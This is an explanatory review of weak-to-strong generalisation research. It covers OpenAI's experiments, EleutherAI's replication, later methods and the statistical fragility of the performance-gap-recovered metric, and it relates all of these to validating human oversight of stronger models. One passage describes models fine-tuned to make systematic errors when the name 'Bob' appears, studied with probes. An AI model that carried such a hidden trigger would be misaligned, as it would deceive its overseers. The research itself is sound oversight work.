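# Why weak-to-strong results vary across datasets and model sizes, and what that means for validating oversight methods

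## How a weak-to-strong experiment works

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a large AI model learns a task from a smaller model's imperfect answers and becomes more accurate than the smaller model. Researchers study it because people may come to be in the smaller model's position, supervising models more capable than they are. Developers now shape the behaviour of language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds of output more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, no rater can reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. The ratings will then contain mistakes, and the model will be trained on them.

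The problem is hard to study directly because people who cannot judge a model's work also cannot measure how well a training method coped with their bad judgement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, used an analogy instead. A small language model takes the place of the human, a much larger one takes the place of the superhuman system, and the researchers already have the right answers to the task. The models all came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so the largest had used roughly ten million times as much as the smallest. A peer-reviewed version (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

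The experiment needs no human participants and works with any pair of models, so it is cheap to repeat. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated it with two openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to supervise Llama 3 8B (eight billion), and reported the results in a blog post, *Experiments in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) cites the post as a 2024 work by Adam Scherlis, Alex Mallen, Lucia Quirke and Nora Belrose. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter model to supervise one of four billion, because they wanted a large gap in ability between the two models and a weak model that still did better than chance.

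### The procedure, step by step

An experiment starts from a dataset with correct answers. SciQ, for instance, is a collection of multiple-choice science questions. Burns and colleagues turned each question into separate yes-or-no items, every one pairing the question with a single candidate answer. The label is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They kept the two labels in roughly equal numbers, and exactly equal in the test set, so a model that guesses scores 50%. From there the steps are these:

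1. The researchers split the labelled data in half. Items that share a question or a passage go into the same half, which stops the supervisor from labelling questions it has already seen answered.
2. They fine-tune the small model on the first half with the correct labels. (Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on one particular task.) This produces the weak supervisor, which has learned the task as well as a model of its size can.
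3. The weak supervisor labels the second half. Its labels are usually probabilities, such as 0.8 for "probably right", and some of them point the wrong way.
4. The researchers fine-tune the large model on the second half with those weak labels. This is the strong student. Nobody shows it a correct label at any stage of the fine-tuning.
5. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model can do on the task when its teaching is good.
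6. They score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on a separate test set with correct labels.

The setup varies by task. For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on 50,000 puzzles, had it label another 50,000 and tested on 5,000. Each weak label was the move to which the small model gave the highest probability, and the student had to produce the best move. They also tried reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. The "correct" labels for this task were the raters' recorded preferences, so ground truth in these experiments means whatever labels the researchers treat as correct.

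Mallen and Belrose split the data less cleanly. They trained the supervisor on 8,000 items, then collected its predictions on those items and up to 50,500 new ones. Models tend to do better on items they have trained on, so the labels the student received for the original 8,000 were probably more accurate than those for the new items. They also caution that some of their datasets draw training and test items from slightly different distributions, so the accuracy of the weak labels is an imperfect guide to accuracy on the test.

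Training pushes the student to match the weak labels, including their mistakes, and Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data a naive fit should end in perfect imitation. The student may still beat its supervisor because of knowledge from its pretraining. A large model trained on a lot of scientific text may need the weak labels only to identify which question to answer. In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a stronger prior on the truth.

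The experiment differs from human supervision in at least two ways, both of which Burns and colleagues point out. Future models will have trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's errors, whereas no one has trained today's large models to predict the errors of small ones. The benchmark tasks also resemble material that was probably in the large models' pretraining data, while superhuman knowledge may never appear in any text. Either difference could make the experimental results better than those we would get from humans supervising superhuman models.

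### Performance gap recovered

The usual summary of an experiment is a single number, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 70% of the test items right, the strong student 80% and the strong ceiling 90%. The student scores 10 points higher than its supervisor, and training on correct labels would have added 20 points, so the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. On a test of 1,000 items, the supervisor makes 300 mistakes, the student 200 and the ceiling 100, so the student removes half as many mistakes as training on correct labels would.

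A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as if it had trained on correct labels, and a PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly always scores 0, but a score of 0 does not prove imitation, because a student could also match the supervisor's 70% accuracy while making different mistakes.

PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A student that scored 65% in the example would have a PGR of −0.25, because it did worse than the model that taught it. EleutherAI ran some experiments with probes, simple classifiers fitted to the large model's internal activations, instead of full fine-tuning. A few of the resulting PGRs were so low that the team cropped them from its graph. A student that scored 92% would have a PGR of 1.1. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), a study of interactive tasks, reports a similar result.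 A search procedure selected the best steps from a small model's attempts, and a large model trained on those steps beat one fine-tuned on expert demonstrations. The term "ceiling" is therefore slightly misleading, because it refers to the result of one way of training on correct labels, which another method can exceed.

PGR also depends on which performance measure the researchers use. Burns and colleagues use accuracy, the share of items that a model gets right. EleutherAI uses ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The PGR formula is the same for both, but the same models can have a different PGR on each measure.

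### Who holds the correct labels

Every term in the formula is a score against correct labels, so the experimenters can compute a PGR only because they chose a task whose answers they already had. The supervisor of a superhuman system would be using it because they lacked those answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they say they use the labels "for scientific and evaluation purposes" and expect nobody to have them for superhuman tasks that people cannot evaluate.

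A real overseer could do without some of these labels. The experiment trains the small model on correct answers to give it a realistic level of competence as a supervisor, which a human supervisor already has. The overseer could also do without the ceiling, since it is only a reference point. Losing the test score is much more serious, because the overseer then can't tell whether the trained student is the one that scores 80% or the one that scores 65%.

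The set-up of Wen and colleagues shows the dependence clearly. They had AI agents, rather than human researchers, look for better weak-to-strong training methods, and they removed all training and test labels from the agents' working environment. An agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR, but the overseer of a superhuman system would have no such server.

It helps, then, to keep track of which data carry which labels. EleutherAI lists four splits, and Burns and colleagues use the same arrangement for their language tasks:

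| Split | What the researchers use it for | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's training set | Teaching the weak supervisor the task | Correct |
| Student's training set | Teaching the strong student | Weak |
| Validation set | Deciding when to stop training the student | Weak |
| Test set | Scoring supervisor, student and ceiling | Correct |

The validation set is the one most likely to mislead. It holds the supervisor's labels instead of the correct labels used in ordinary machine learning, so it measures how well the student agrees with the supervisor. A student that reproduced all of the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, would get the best possible score. The researchers accept this because a real overseer would be in the same position. Burns and colleagues also tried stopping each student when it scored best against the correct labels. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by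 about 10 percentage points over stopping by weak labels, but they call the practice cheating and do not count it as a valid method.

Test sets also differ in how separate they are from the data used to develop the method. Burns and colleagues checked their students against correct labels many times while refining their techniques, which risked tailoring the techniques to those tasks. As a precaution, they kept about half of the language datasets, and GPT-4, out of that process. Wen and colleagues gave every task two test splits, one that resembled the training data and one that differed from it. For chat preferences, the second split came from other datasets, and for coding it contained harder problems from the same collection. They also developed their methods on chat preferences alone, then tested whether the methods carried over to mathematics and coding. A good score on a dataset that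 played no part in development is stronger evidence than a good score on unseen items from a dataset that did.

### The claim to be examined

EleutherAI found that students generally beat their supervisors, but the margin varied strongly between datasets. Because results were inconsistent across tasks and model sizes, EleutherAI concludes that people supervising superhuman models need a "validation set". Even when a model generalises as intended, someone has to verify that it did, which requires "a ground-truth signal more reliable than naive human supervision".

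The post presumably uses "naive human supervision" to mean people judging outputs directly, without special tools or expert help. The validation set it calls for differs from the validation split in the team's own experiments, which held only weak labels. The conclusion depends on four premises, each of which could fail separately. The variation must be real and not just a product of how researchers measure it. It must be hard to forecast from anything an overseer could compute without correct labels. Unaided human judgement must be too unreliable to serve as the check, and some better signal must be obtainable. The post does not say where that signal would come from.

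## How much the results differ by dataset, task and model size

Burns and colleagues ran the same experiment on very different tasks, and their December 2023 results are still the starting point for later work. They used 22 public language datasets, a collection of chess puzzles, and OpenAI's records of which chatbot replies raters preferred. The language datasets cover tasks such as ethical judgement, commonsense reasoning, classifying sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All the models were base models, which are pretrained but not trained as assistants. The researchers paired many supervisor sizes with many student sizes and calculated the PGR for each pair. Papers usually write PGR as a percentage, so 50% is the same as 0.5.

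### OpenAI's results on language, chess and chat preferences

The language tasks gave the best results. With plain fine-tuning, which trains the student on the weak labels and adds nothing else, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very small and the student had used many orders of magnitude more compute. The largest students often recovered more than 50%. PGR rose with both supervisor size and student size. If the trend with student size held for future systems, better models would learn more from the same imperfect labels. But these figures are medians across the 22 datasets, and results varied widely between them. On some, larger models did worse than smaller ones even when trained on correct labels.

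On chess puzzles, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on language tasks. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero, and student accuracy barely rose with student size. When the supervisor and student were close in size, PGR could exceed 40%.

Burns and colleagues also compared the chess students with the same models before fine-tuning. The pretraining data included chess games, all from players rated at least 1800, so the models had already learned something about good moves. Some large students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than they had before fine-tuning. PGR doesn't measure this drop because it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling, so a student that beats its supervisor has a positive PGR even if fine-tuning made it worse at the task.

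Chat preferences gave the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was close in size to the student. This is discouraging because training a reward model on human ratings is central to how developers align chatbots. Burns and colleagues conclude from their results as a whole that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models unless researchers add something to it.

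Some of the difference in PGR between tasks may come from the training recipe and the form of the answer. The language students made two passes through their data and stopped early when their agreement with the weak labels peaked. The chess students made five passes and the reward models one, and neither group stopped early. The chess students also had to produce a move instead of a yes or no. These differences are a less convincing explanation for the opposite trends with student size, since the researchers used the same recipe for every model size within a task.

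A small experiment with images suggests that the basic effect isn't confined to language models. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were simple classifiers on top of DINO models, which are pretrained on images without labels. The experiment therefore avoids one of the main doubts about the language results, that the student's pretraining data may have included the answers. PGR was 58% for one student and 42% for a more capable one. The more capable student ended up more accurate (64.2% against 60.7%), but its ceiling was so much higher that it recovered a smaller share of the gap.

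### Remedies that worked on one task and not another

Burns and colleagues then tried to improve on plain fine-tuning. Their most successful idea for the language tasks was the confidence loss, an extra training term that rewards the student for trusting its own answer when that answer conflicts with the weak label. In full, the loss is

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

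Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the student assigns to "yes" on item $x$, and $f_w(x)$ is the probability that the supervisor assigned. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from its target. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own answer rounded to 1 (yes) if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and to 0 (no) otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts.

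Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.3 probability of being right and the student gives it 0.9. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3. With the threshold at 0.5, the student's prediction rounds to 1, and with $\alpha$ at 0.5, the combined target is halfway between 0.3 and 1, or 0.65. This target lowers the student's probability but is still above the threshold, so it favours the same answer. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target rises to about 0.83.

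The researchers raised $\alpha$ gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also adjusted the threshold for every batch so that exactly half of the items counted as a yes, which works because they had balanced the datasets in advance. For most pairs of models it made little difference, but in a few settings it helped a lot. The same adjustment would be hard to use on tasks with many possible answers, such as choosing chess moves.

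With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and on many datasets the student came close to its ceiling. But with smaller students the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and when the supervisor and student were close in size it gave little benefit or did some harm. This is probably because the loss increases the student's confidence in whichever answer it already rates most likely, which should help only if those answers are better than the supervisor's labels. That is much more likely for a large student with a tiny supervisor than for a small student.

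Bootstrapping was the remedy that worked for chess. The researchers had a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for a larger one still, instead of having the small model supervise a very large one directly. They used two intermediate sizes before the final student and gave each step a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had previously levelled off. In preliminary tests, the same method gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

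Burns and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for the difference. Bootstrapping replaces one large jump with several small ones, so it should help where small jumps work much better than large ones, as they did in chess. On the language and reward-modelling tasks, PGR stayed about the same or rose as the gap widened, so there was less to gain from splitting the gap into smaller jumps. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it relies on PGRs that a real overseer could not compute.

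The results also depended on how the student received the weak labels, and this effect varied with the student's size. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues put a few weakly labelled examples in the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Small students did badly with prompting. For the largest students, prompting matched or beat plain fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss was still generally better than either.

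Several other standard techniques gave no consistent benefit. The researchers tried averaging the model's weights over the course of training, limiting how much fine-tuning could change them, and rewarding the student for giving the same answer to a rephrased question. They also tried training only on the 5% to 20% of items in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Burns and colleagues caution that they did not tune every method carefully, so some that failed might work with better tuning.

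### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI tested whether the language results hold for openly available models from different developers. Its Qwen supervisor and Llama student have different architectures and training data, whereas OpenAI's language models all came from one family. The team used the 22 language datasets from the original study, counted SciQ twice (with and without a passage of supporting evidence) and added two more, for a total of 25. All the models were almost perfect on four of these, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on each of the other 21.

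That result is clear on whether the effect exists. Unless the post states otherwise, though, the team's runs included the confidence loss, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, so the main finding isn't strictly about plain fine-tuning. The separate comparison of loss functions suggests that the confidence loss makes little difference at these model sizes.

In that comparison, the confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. That is a fairly good record, since a fair coin would do that well about once in 75 attempts. But the team also ran two tests that account for the size of each difference, and neither gave a clear result. A paired t-test, which checks whether the average effect is above zero, gave p = .135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = .079. This is probably because the confidence loss fell behind by more on the other five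 datasets than it typically gained on the 16. Someone who used it on a new dataset would therefore probably gain a little, with some chance of losing more.

This effect is much smaller than the jump from 25% to nearly 80%, but the two studies don't contradict each other. EleutherAI estimated where its models would fall on OpenAI's chart by assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of a model's size. On those assumptions, its student would have roughly 1/60,000 of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI's chart shows hardly any benefit from the confidence loss at that scale. The estimate is rough because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but the two studies' results seem consistent for small models, and the replication doesn't seem to test the large-model result.

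EleutherAI tried a range of other changes, most of which follow from its view that a student should stay close to what it already finds natural:

- **Strong-to-strong training.** The trained student relabels its own training data, and a fresh copy of the large model trains on the new labels. If the student is more accurate than its supervisor, the new labels should be better than the old ones. The team did this twice in a row and found no consistent improvement.
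- **Other loss functions.** One version penalised the student for being uncertain without rounding its answers. Another trained the student only on items about which it was still unsure. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy.
- **Probes.** The team trained probes on the weak labels and tested them in place of a fully trained student. They did badly on many datasets and occasionally beat the student on others.
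- **Relabelling and filtering.** The team also used the probes to clean the data, either by replacing the weak labels with the probe's predictions or by dropping the 10% or so of items where the probe and the label disagreed most. Both did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

The probe results are a little surprising because Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that experiments with probes followed much the same trends as full fine-tuning, and used them to try out ideas quickly. But in their experiments a probe on the small model supplied the weak labels, while EleutherAI's probes learned from the labels of a fully fine-tuned supervisor. The two groups also used different models. EleutherAI tried varying the layer and the strength of regularisation but found no setting that was clearly better.

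EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly all of the large model's knowledge of these tasks, which would explain why so many different changes failed to help. The changes may also have been too weak, or an 8-billion-parameter model may have too few good tendencies of its own. EleutherAI warns that its negative results may not carry over to larger models.

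### Differences between datasets with the same models

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports results that count against differences in supervisor ability as a full explanation for why PGR varies between tasks. Lang, Huang and Li trained Qwen-14B on labels from GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, using three of OpenAI's language datasets: SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense understanding of short stories and everyday situations).

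The GPT-2 supervisor was about equally accurate on SciQ, CosmosQA and BoolQ, at 64.7%, 64.9% and 67.2%. The strong ceilings were also similar, at 93.4%, 89.9% and 89.7%. But with plain fine-tuning, the student recovered 46% of the gap on SciQ, 21% on CosmosQA and 4% on BoolQ. It beat its supervisor by 13 points on SciQ and by one point on BoolQ. An overseer who knew the supervisor's accuracy and could guess the ceiling still could not have predicted these differences.

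Lang and colleagues then replaced GPT-2 with Qwen-1.8B, a better supervisor with 79% to 84% accuracy. PGR hardly changed on SciQ (45%) or CosmosQA (21%), but rose to 18% on BoolQ. In this experiment, the dataset mattered more than the choice of supervisor.

How researchers split a single dataset can matter just as much. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-3B to supervise Qwen2.5-7B on ARC (school science questions), Quartz (questions about how one quantity affects another) and a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. They split each dataset both at random and by difficulty. In the difficulty split, the supervisor learned from easy questions and then labelled hard ones for the student.

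Their accuracies imply that with a random split, the ordinary student, which has a single supervisor, had a PGR of about 51% on ARC, 49% on Quartz and 28% on mathematics. With the easy-to-hard split, the implied PGRs were about 29%, 35% and 82%, so mathematics went from the lowest to the highest. On the hard mathematics problems, the supervisor scored 33% and its student scored 56%.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Agrawal and colleagues also trained the student on the correctly labelled data that the supervisor had learned from. The student's success on hard mathematics may be largely due to those labels. Still, the datasets rank differently under the two splits, even though both splits use the same pair of models and the same kind of training. Anyone claiming that weak-to-strong generalisation is poor on mathematics would need to specify which mathematics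 questions they mean and how those questions relate to what the supervisor knows.

PGR also varies with the models used. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the starting PGR on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, was 7% when Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B and 51% with DeepSeek models. On MATH, a harder set, it was 36% for Llama and 66% for DeepSeek. Part of the contrast on GSM8K arises because the Llama supervisor and ceiling were less than six points apart, so a few correct answers can change PGR a lot. The Llama gap on MATH was about 20 points, which makes the lower PGR there harder to dismiss.

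Training a student on many tasks at once may not even out these differences. *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) used eight datasets that cover mathematics, planning, fact-checking, reasoning about time and other skills. On average, a student trained on all eight together did about as well as separate students trained on one each.

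Zhou and colleagues then made the labels worse for some skills by taking them from a smaller supervisor. Scores on the other skills hardly changed, and the same was true when the researchers removed some skills from the training data. So good supervision in one area does not seem to make up for bad supervision in another, at least across these eight datasets. A good average can also hide a skill on which the student has learned very little, so an overseer would probably have to check each skill separately.

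### What happens as models grow

Model size is the variable most relevant to supervising superhuman models. OpenAI's experiments produced opposite trends with model size for language tasks and chess, and later results don't show a consistent trend either.

Zhou and colleagues used models from the Qwen1.5 family. With a half-billion-parameter supervisor and ordinary training, students recovered about 30% of the gap on average across the eight datasets. PGR fell slightly as the students grew to 7 billion parameters, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to larger models already doing well and having less room to improve. They later extended the experiment up to a 32-billion-parameter supervisor and a 72-billion-parameter student. PGR with their own training method, described below, stayed above 30% throughout.

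*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which studies training models to behave as users want, reports larger gains when the supervisor and student were closer in size. A student with 7 billion parameters (7B) gained more from a 7B supervisor than from a 1.5B one. But a 7B student with a 3B supervisor also gained more than a 3B student with a 1.5B supervisor, although the first pair was further apart in size.

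Comparisons like these are hard to generalize from because the gap between the models can change in two ways. If we keep the student fixed, a smaller gap means a bigger supervisor, whose labels will usually be better, so better labels alone could explain any improvement. If we keep the supervisor fixed, a smaller gap means a less capable student. The second comparison is the relevant one for human oversight, because human supervisors will stay roughly as capable as they are while the models improve. In that comparison, OpenAI's language and chess results show opposite trends.

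Agrawal and colleagues' method of combining several supervisors improved results at most model sizes, but not when the models were too small to learn anything useful about the task. They tested many pairs of Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on Quartz. For this test they left out the correctly labelled data, to stay closer to OpenAI's design.

None of these replications uses a student as large as OpenAI's largest. Their largest students have 70 to 72 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-4's size if EleutherAI's guess is right. The confidence loss worked best with GPT-4 as the student, so the original study's most impressive result, a median PGR of nearly 80%, has the least independent support.

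### Which training method does best

Lang and colleagues ran six existing or baseline methods, plus their own, on the same datasets with the same student, which makes their comparison especially useful. The table gives PGR as a rounded percentage for each dataset and supervisor.

| Training method | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B |
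|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 46 | 4 | 21 | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Confidence loss | 61 | −11 | 27 | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Product loss | 59 | −16 | 28 | 58 | 32 | 36 |
| Adaptive loss | 32 | −8 | 3 | 60 | 26 | 9 |
| Reverse KL loss | 48 | 6 | 31 | 50 | 34 | 31 |
| JS loss | 53 | 4 | 21 | 52 | 40 | 26 |
| Selective training (their own) | 65 | 15 | 35 | 71 | 41 | 45 |

The confidence loss raised PGR on SciQ by about 15 points with either supervisor. On BoolQ it helped by a similar amount when Qwen-1.8B supplied the labels, but when GPT-2 supplied them, it made the student worse than its supervisor. GPT-2 was the weaker of the two supervisors, so this result fits poorly with the simple rule one might take from OpenAI's results, that the confidence loss helps most when the supervisor is much weaker than the student.

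Excluding the paper's own method, five different methods come first across the six columns. Some of these leads are too small to take seriously. On SciQ with Qwen-1.8B, the best loss beat the next by 0.1 points of accuracy. But the adaptive loss, which adjusts how much weight the student's own predictions get, was clearly worse than plain fine-tuning on SciQ with one supervisor and clearly better with the other. The SciQ results would not have shown which loss works best on BoolQ.

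Selective training came first in every column, although its lead on BoolQ with Qwen-1.8B was negligible. The method trains the large student model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. When the student is confident that it does, it learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from a smoothed version of the weak label. Lang and colleagues trained the predictor on questions with correct answers from other datasets. The other methods had no such help, so the comparison isn't quite fair to them. Without the predictor, PGR on CosmosQA fell from 45% to 21%, the same as with plain fine-tuning. On that dataset, at least, the advantage seems to depend on correct labels from other datasets.

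The confidence loss also did badly when the data shifted. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes tests of text classification on data unlike the original training data. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised one of 8 billion, PGR was 11% with plain fine-tuning and about 0% with the confidence loss. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model supervised one of 7 billion, the figures were 30% and 18%. Each figure is an average of three runs. The confidence loss did worse in both families, but only by about half a point of accuracy, because the supervisor and the ceiling were only about four points apart.

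RAVEN, the method the paper proposes, reached 75% and 86% in those tests with three weak supervisors instead of one. Extra supervisors can help a great deal, but only if they are combined well. A plain ensemble of three did slightly worse than a single supervisor in both families, and another method with three supervisors had a PGR of −29% in one family and −43% in the other. A way of combining supervisors that works for one model family may also be useless for another. Co-supervised learning, an earlier method that combines specialised supervisors, did much better than plain fine-tuning for the Llama models (45% against 11%) but slightly worse for the Qwen models (28% against 30%).

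Agrawal and colleagues got better results with an ensemble. They trained up to five weak supervisors in turn, each focused on the parts of the answers that earlier ones had got wrong, and combined their predictions word by word. On all nine tests, the student trained on the combined predictions was 1 to 4 points more accurate than a student trained by a single supervisor. The researchers chose how many supervisors to combine using a held-out set of labelled examples, which is a modest version of the validation signal that EleutherAI calls for.

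Zhou and colleagues filtered the weak labels instead. They trained a reward model to favour items on which the supervisor and a trained student agreed, and to reject the student's answers where the two disagreed. The final student trained on all the weak data, then on the part the reward model selected. With the half-billion-parameter supervisor, PGR rose from about 30% to about 50%. When a 4-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one, there was hardly any benefit. EleutherAI had also removed items on which a model disagreed with the weak labels, and found no benefit. The two filters differ in many details, so this isn't a failed replication, but it shows that "filter out the suspicious labels" is too vague an instruction to rely on.

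Relabelling the data with the trained student and training a second student on the new labels did not help Zhou and colleagues, or EleutherAI in its similar strong-to-strong experiments. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the second student was less accurate than the first. Mixing the student's labels with the supervisor's helped somewhat, but training on the supervisor's labels alone was still better. Zhou and colleagues think the student becomes overconfident and its labels lose variety. They also found that the student got some items wrong that the supervisor had labelled correctly, so a student that is better on average can discard some of the supervisor's correct labels along with the incorrect ones.

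We should read the successes cautiously. Most of these papers propose a new method, and in each case the new method comes out ahead in the paper's own tests. We would expect this if the methods were good, but also if researchers tended to publish the settings in which their methods won. EleutherAI had no method of its own to promote and found nothing that worked consistently. Researchers also test older methods in newer papers, where they have no reason to favour them. Across these results, the confidence loss is sometimes very helpful and sometimes harmful, and we don't yet have a reliable rule for predicting which.

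The evidence for the basic effect is much stronger. All these groups got positive results from plain fine-tuning, using models from several developers and supervisors of very different quality. The negative PGRs in the experiments above came from attempts to do better than plain fine-tuning. It therefore helps to separate three claims that people often conflate when discussing weak-to-strong generalisation.

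| Claim | Evidence | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Students usually beat their weak supervisors | Burns and colleagues found this in almost every setting, and EleutherAI on all 21 informative datasets. Plain fine-tuning also gave a positive PGR in all six tests by Lang and colleagues. | Well, across many datasets and model families. It does not rule out a student that is worse than the same model before fine-tuning. |
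| Students recover a particular share of the gap | PGR was often above 50% for the largest students on language tasks and about 10% on chat preferences. With GPT-2 as supervisor, it ranged from 4% to 46% on datasets where GPT-2 was about equally accurate. | Poorly. The figure changes with the dataset, the way of splitting it, the model family and the size of the models, and the trend with student size can reverse. |
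| A particular method improves the result | The confidence loss took median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% in OpenAI's most extreme pairing. It had a small and uncertain effect for EleutherAI and pushed PGR below zero on BoolQ with GPT-2. Bootstrapping helped chess much more than language tasks. | Poorly. The best method changes with the task and the supervisor, and some of the most consistent gains relied on extra correct labels. |

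## How much of the variation comes from the measurement

PGR divides by the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling, which is wide on some datasets and almost zero on others. A small gap magnifies any error in the numerator, so two datasets on which students learn equally well can produce very different PGRs. Some of the spread in published results would appear even if weak-to-strong training worked the same way everywhere, and we need to know how much before looking for other causes.

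### Sampling error and small gaps

A test set is only a sample of the questions researchers could have asked, so every score contains some error. For a student with accuracy $s$ on $n$ test items, the standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. If we treat the supervisor's and ceiling's scores as exact, the standard error of PGR is the student's standard error divided by the gap:

$$\text{SE}(\text{PGR}) = \frac{1}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

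Here are two invented cases, each with 1,000 test items and a PGR of 0.5.

| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, student, ceiling | 70%, 80%, 90% | 90%, 91%, 92% |
| Standard error of student's accuracy | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Standard error of PGR | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Approximate 95% interval for PGR | 0.38 to 0.62 | −0.39 to 1.39 |

The narrow-gap student's accuracy is the more precise of the two, but its PGR is almost uninformative, because nine more correct answers would have raised it to 0.95.

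The supervisor's and ceiling's scores contain errors too. Near a PGR of 0.5, an error in either one shifts PGR about half as much as the same error in the student's score. If all three errors were independent, the standard errors of PGR would be about 0.08 and 0.55. In practice the three models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard test set lowers all their scores together and some of the error cancels.

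Published results show the same magnification. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports one student's accuracy as 77.5% ± 0.9 points and its PGR as 42.1% ± 4.2 points. The uncertainty grows almost fivefold even though these numbers imply a fairly wide gap of about 21 points.

Sampling error also doesn't include variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study outside the weak-to-strong literature, repeated the same training with different random seeds, which changed only the order of the data and the starting values of the trained weights. Scores varied between runs by roughly twice the usual sampling error. If the students in the table varied as much, training variation alone would move PGR by about 0.13 with the wide gap and 0.9 with the narrow one. Weak-to-strong experiments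 may be more or less stable than this, but finding out would require repeated runs.

### Saturated datasets

EleutherAI was right to exclude four datasets, OpenBookQA and three of the ETHICS datasets, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was extremely narrow. The supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above .999 ROC AUC on each dataset, so the gap was less than .001, and a change of .0005 in the student's score would have moved PGR by more than 0.5.

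The extremely low PGRs that EleutherAI cropped from its first chart of probe results are harder to interpret. A very low PGR may mean that the probe was terrible, or only somewhat worse than the supervisor on a dataset with a small gap. The team's charts of different probe settings avoid this ambiguity by plotting the plain difference in ROC AUC between the probe and the weak labels.

Both explanations seem to apply in an earlier EleutherAI study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then tested whether probes could recover the right answers from the models' activations on Bob's prompts. To calculate PGR, they used the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers as the floor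 and the score of a probe trained on correct answers as the ceiling. On a dataset about capital cities, the floor and ceiling were 0.89 and 0.93, and the PGRs of nine probe set-ups ranged from −0.93 to −8.43. On a dataset about authors, both rounded to 0.64, and PGR ranged from 5.38 to −23.80.

The −8.43 on the "capitals" dataset partly reflects a real failure, since it implies that the probe's ROC AUC was roughly 0.55, barely better than guessing. But the score makes this failure look far worse than similar failures on datasets with wider gaps, and a near-zero denominator can also produce values of this size, as it does on the "authors" dataset.

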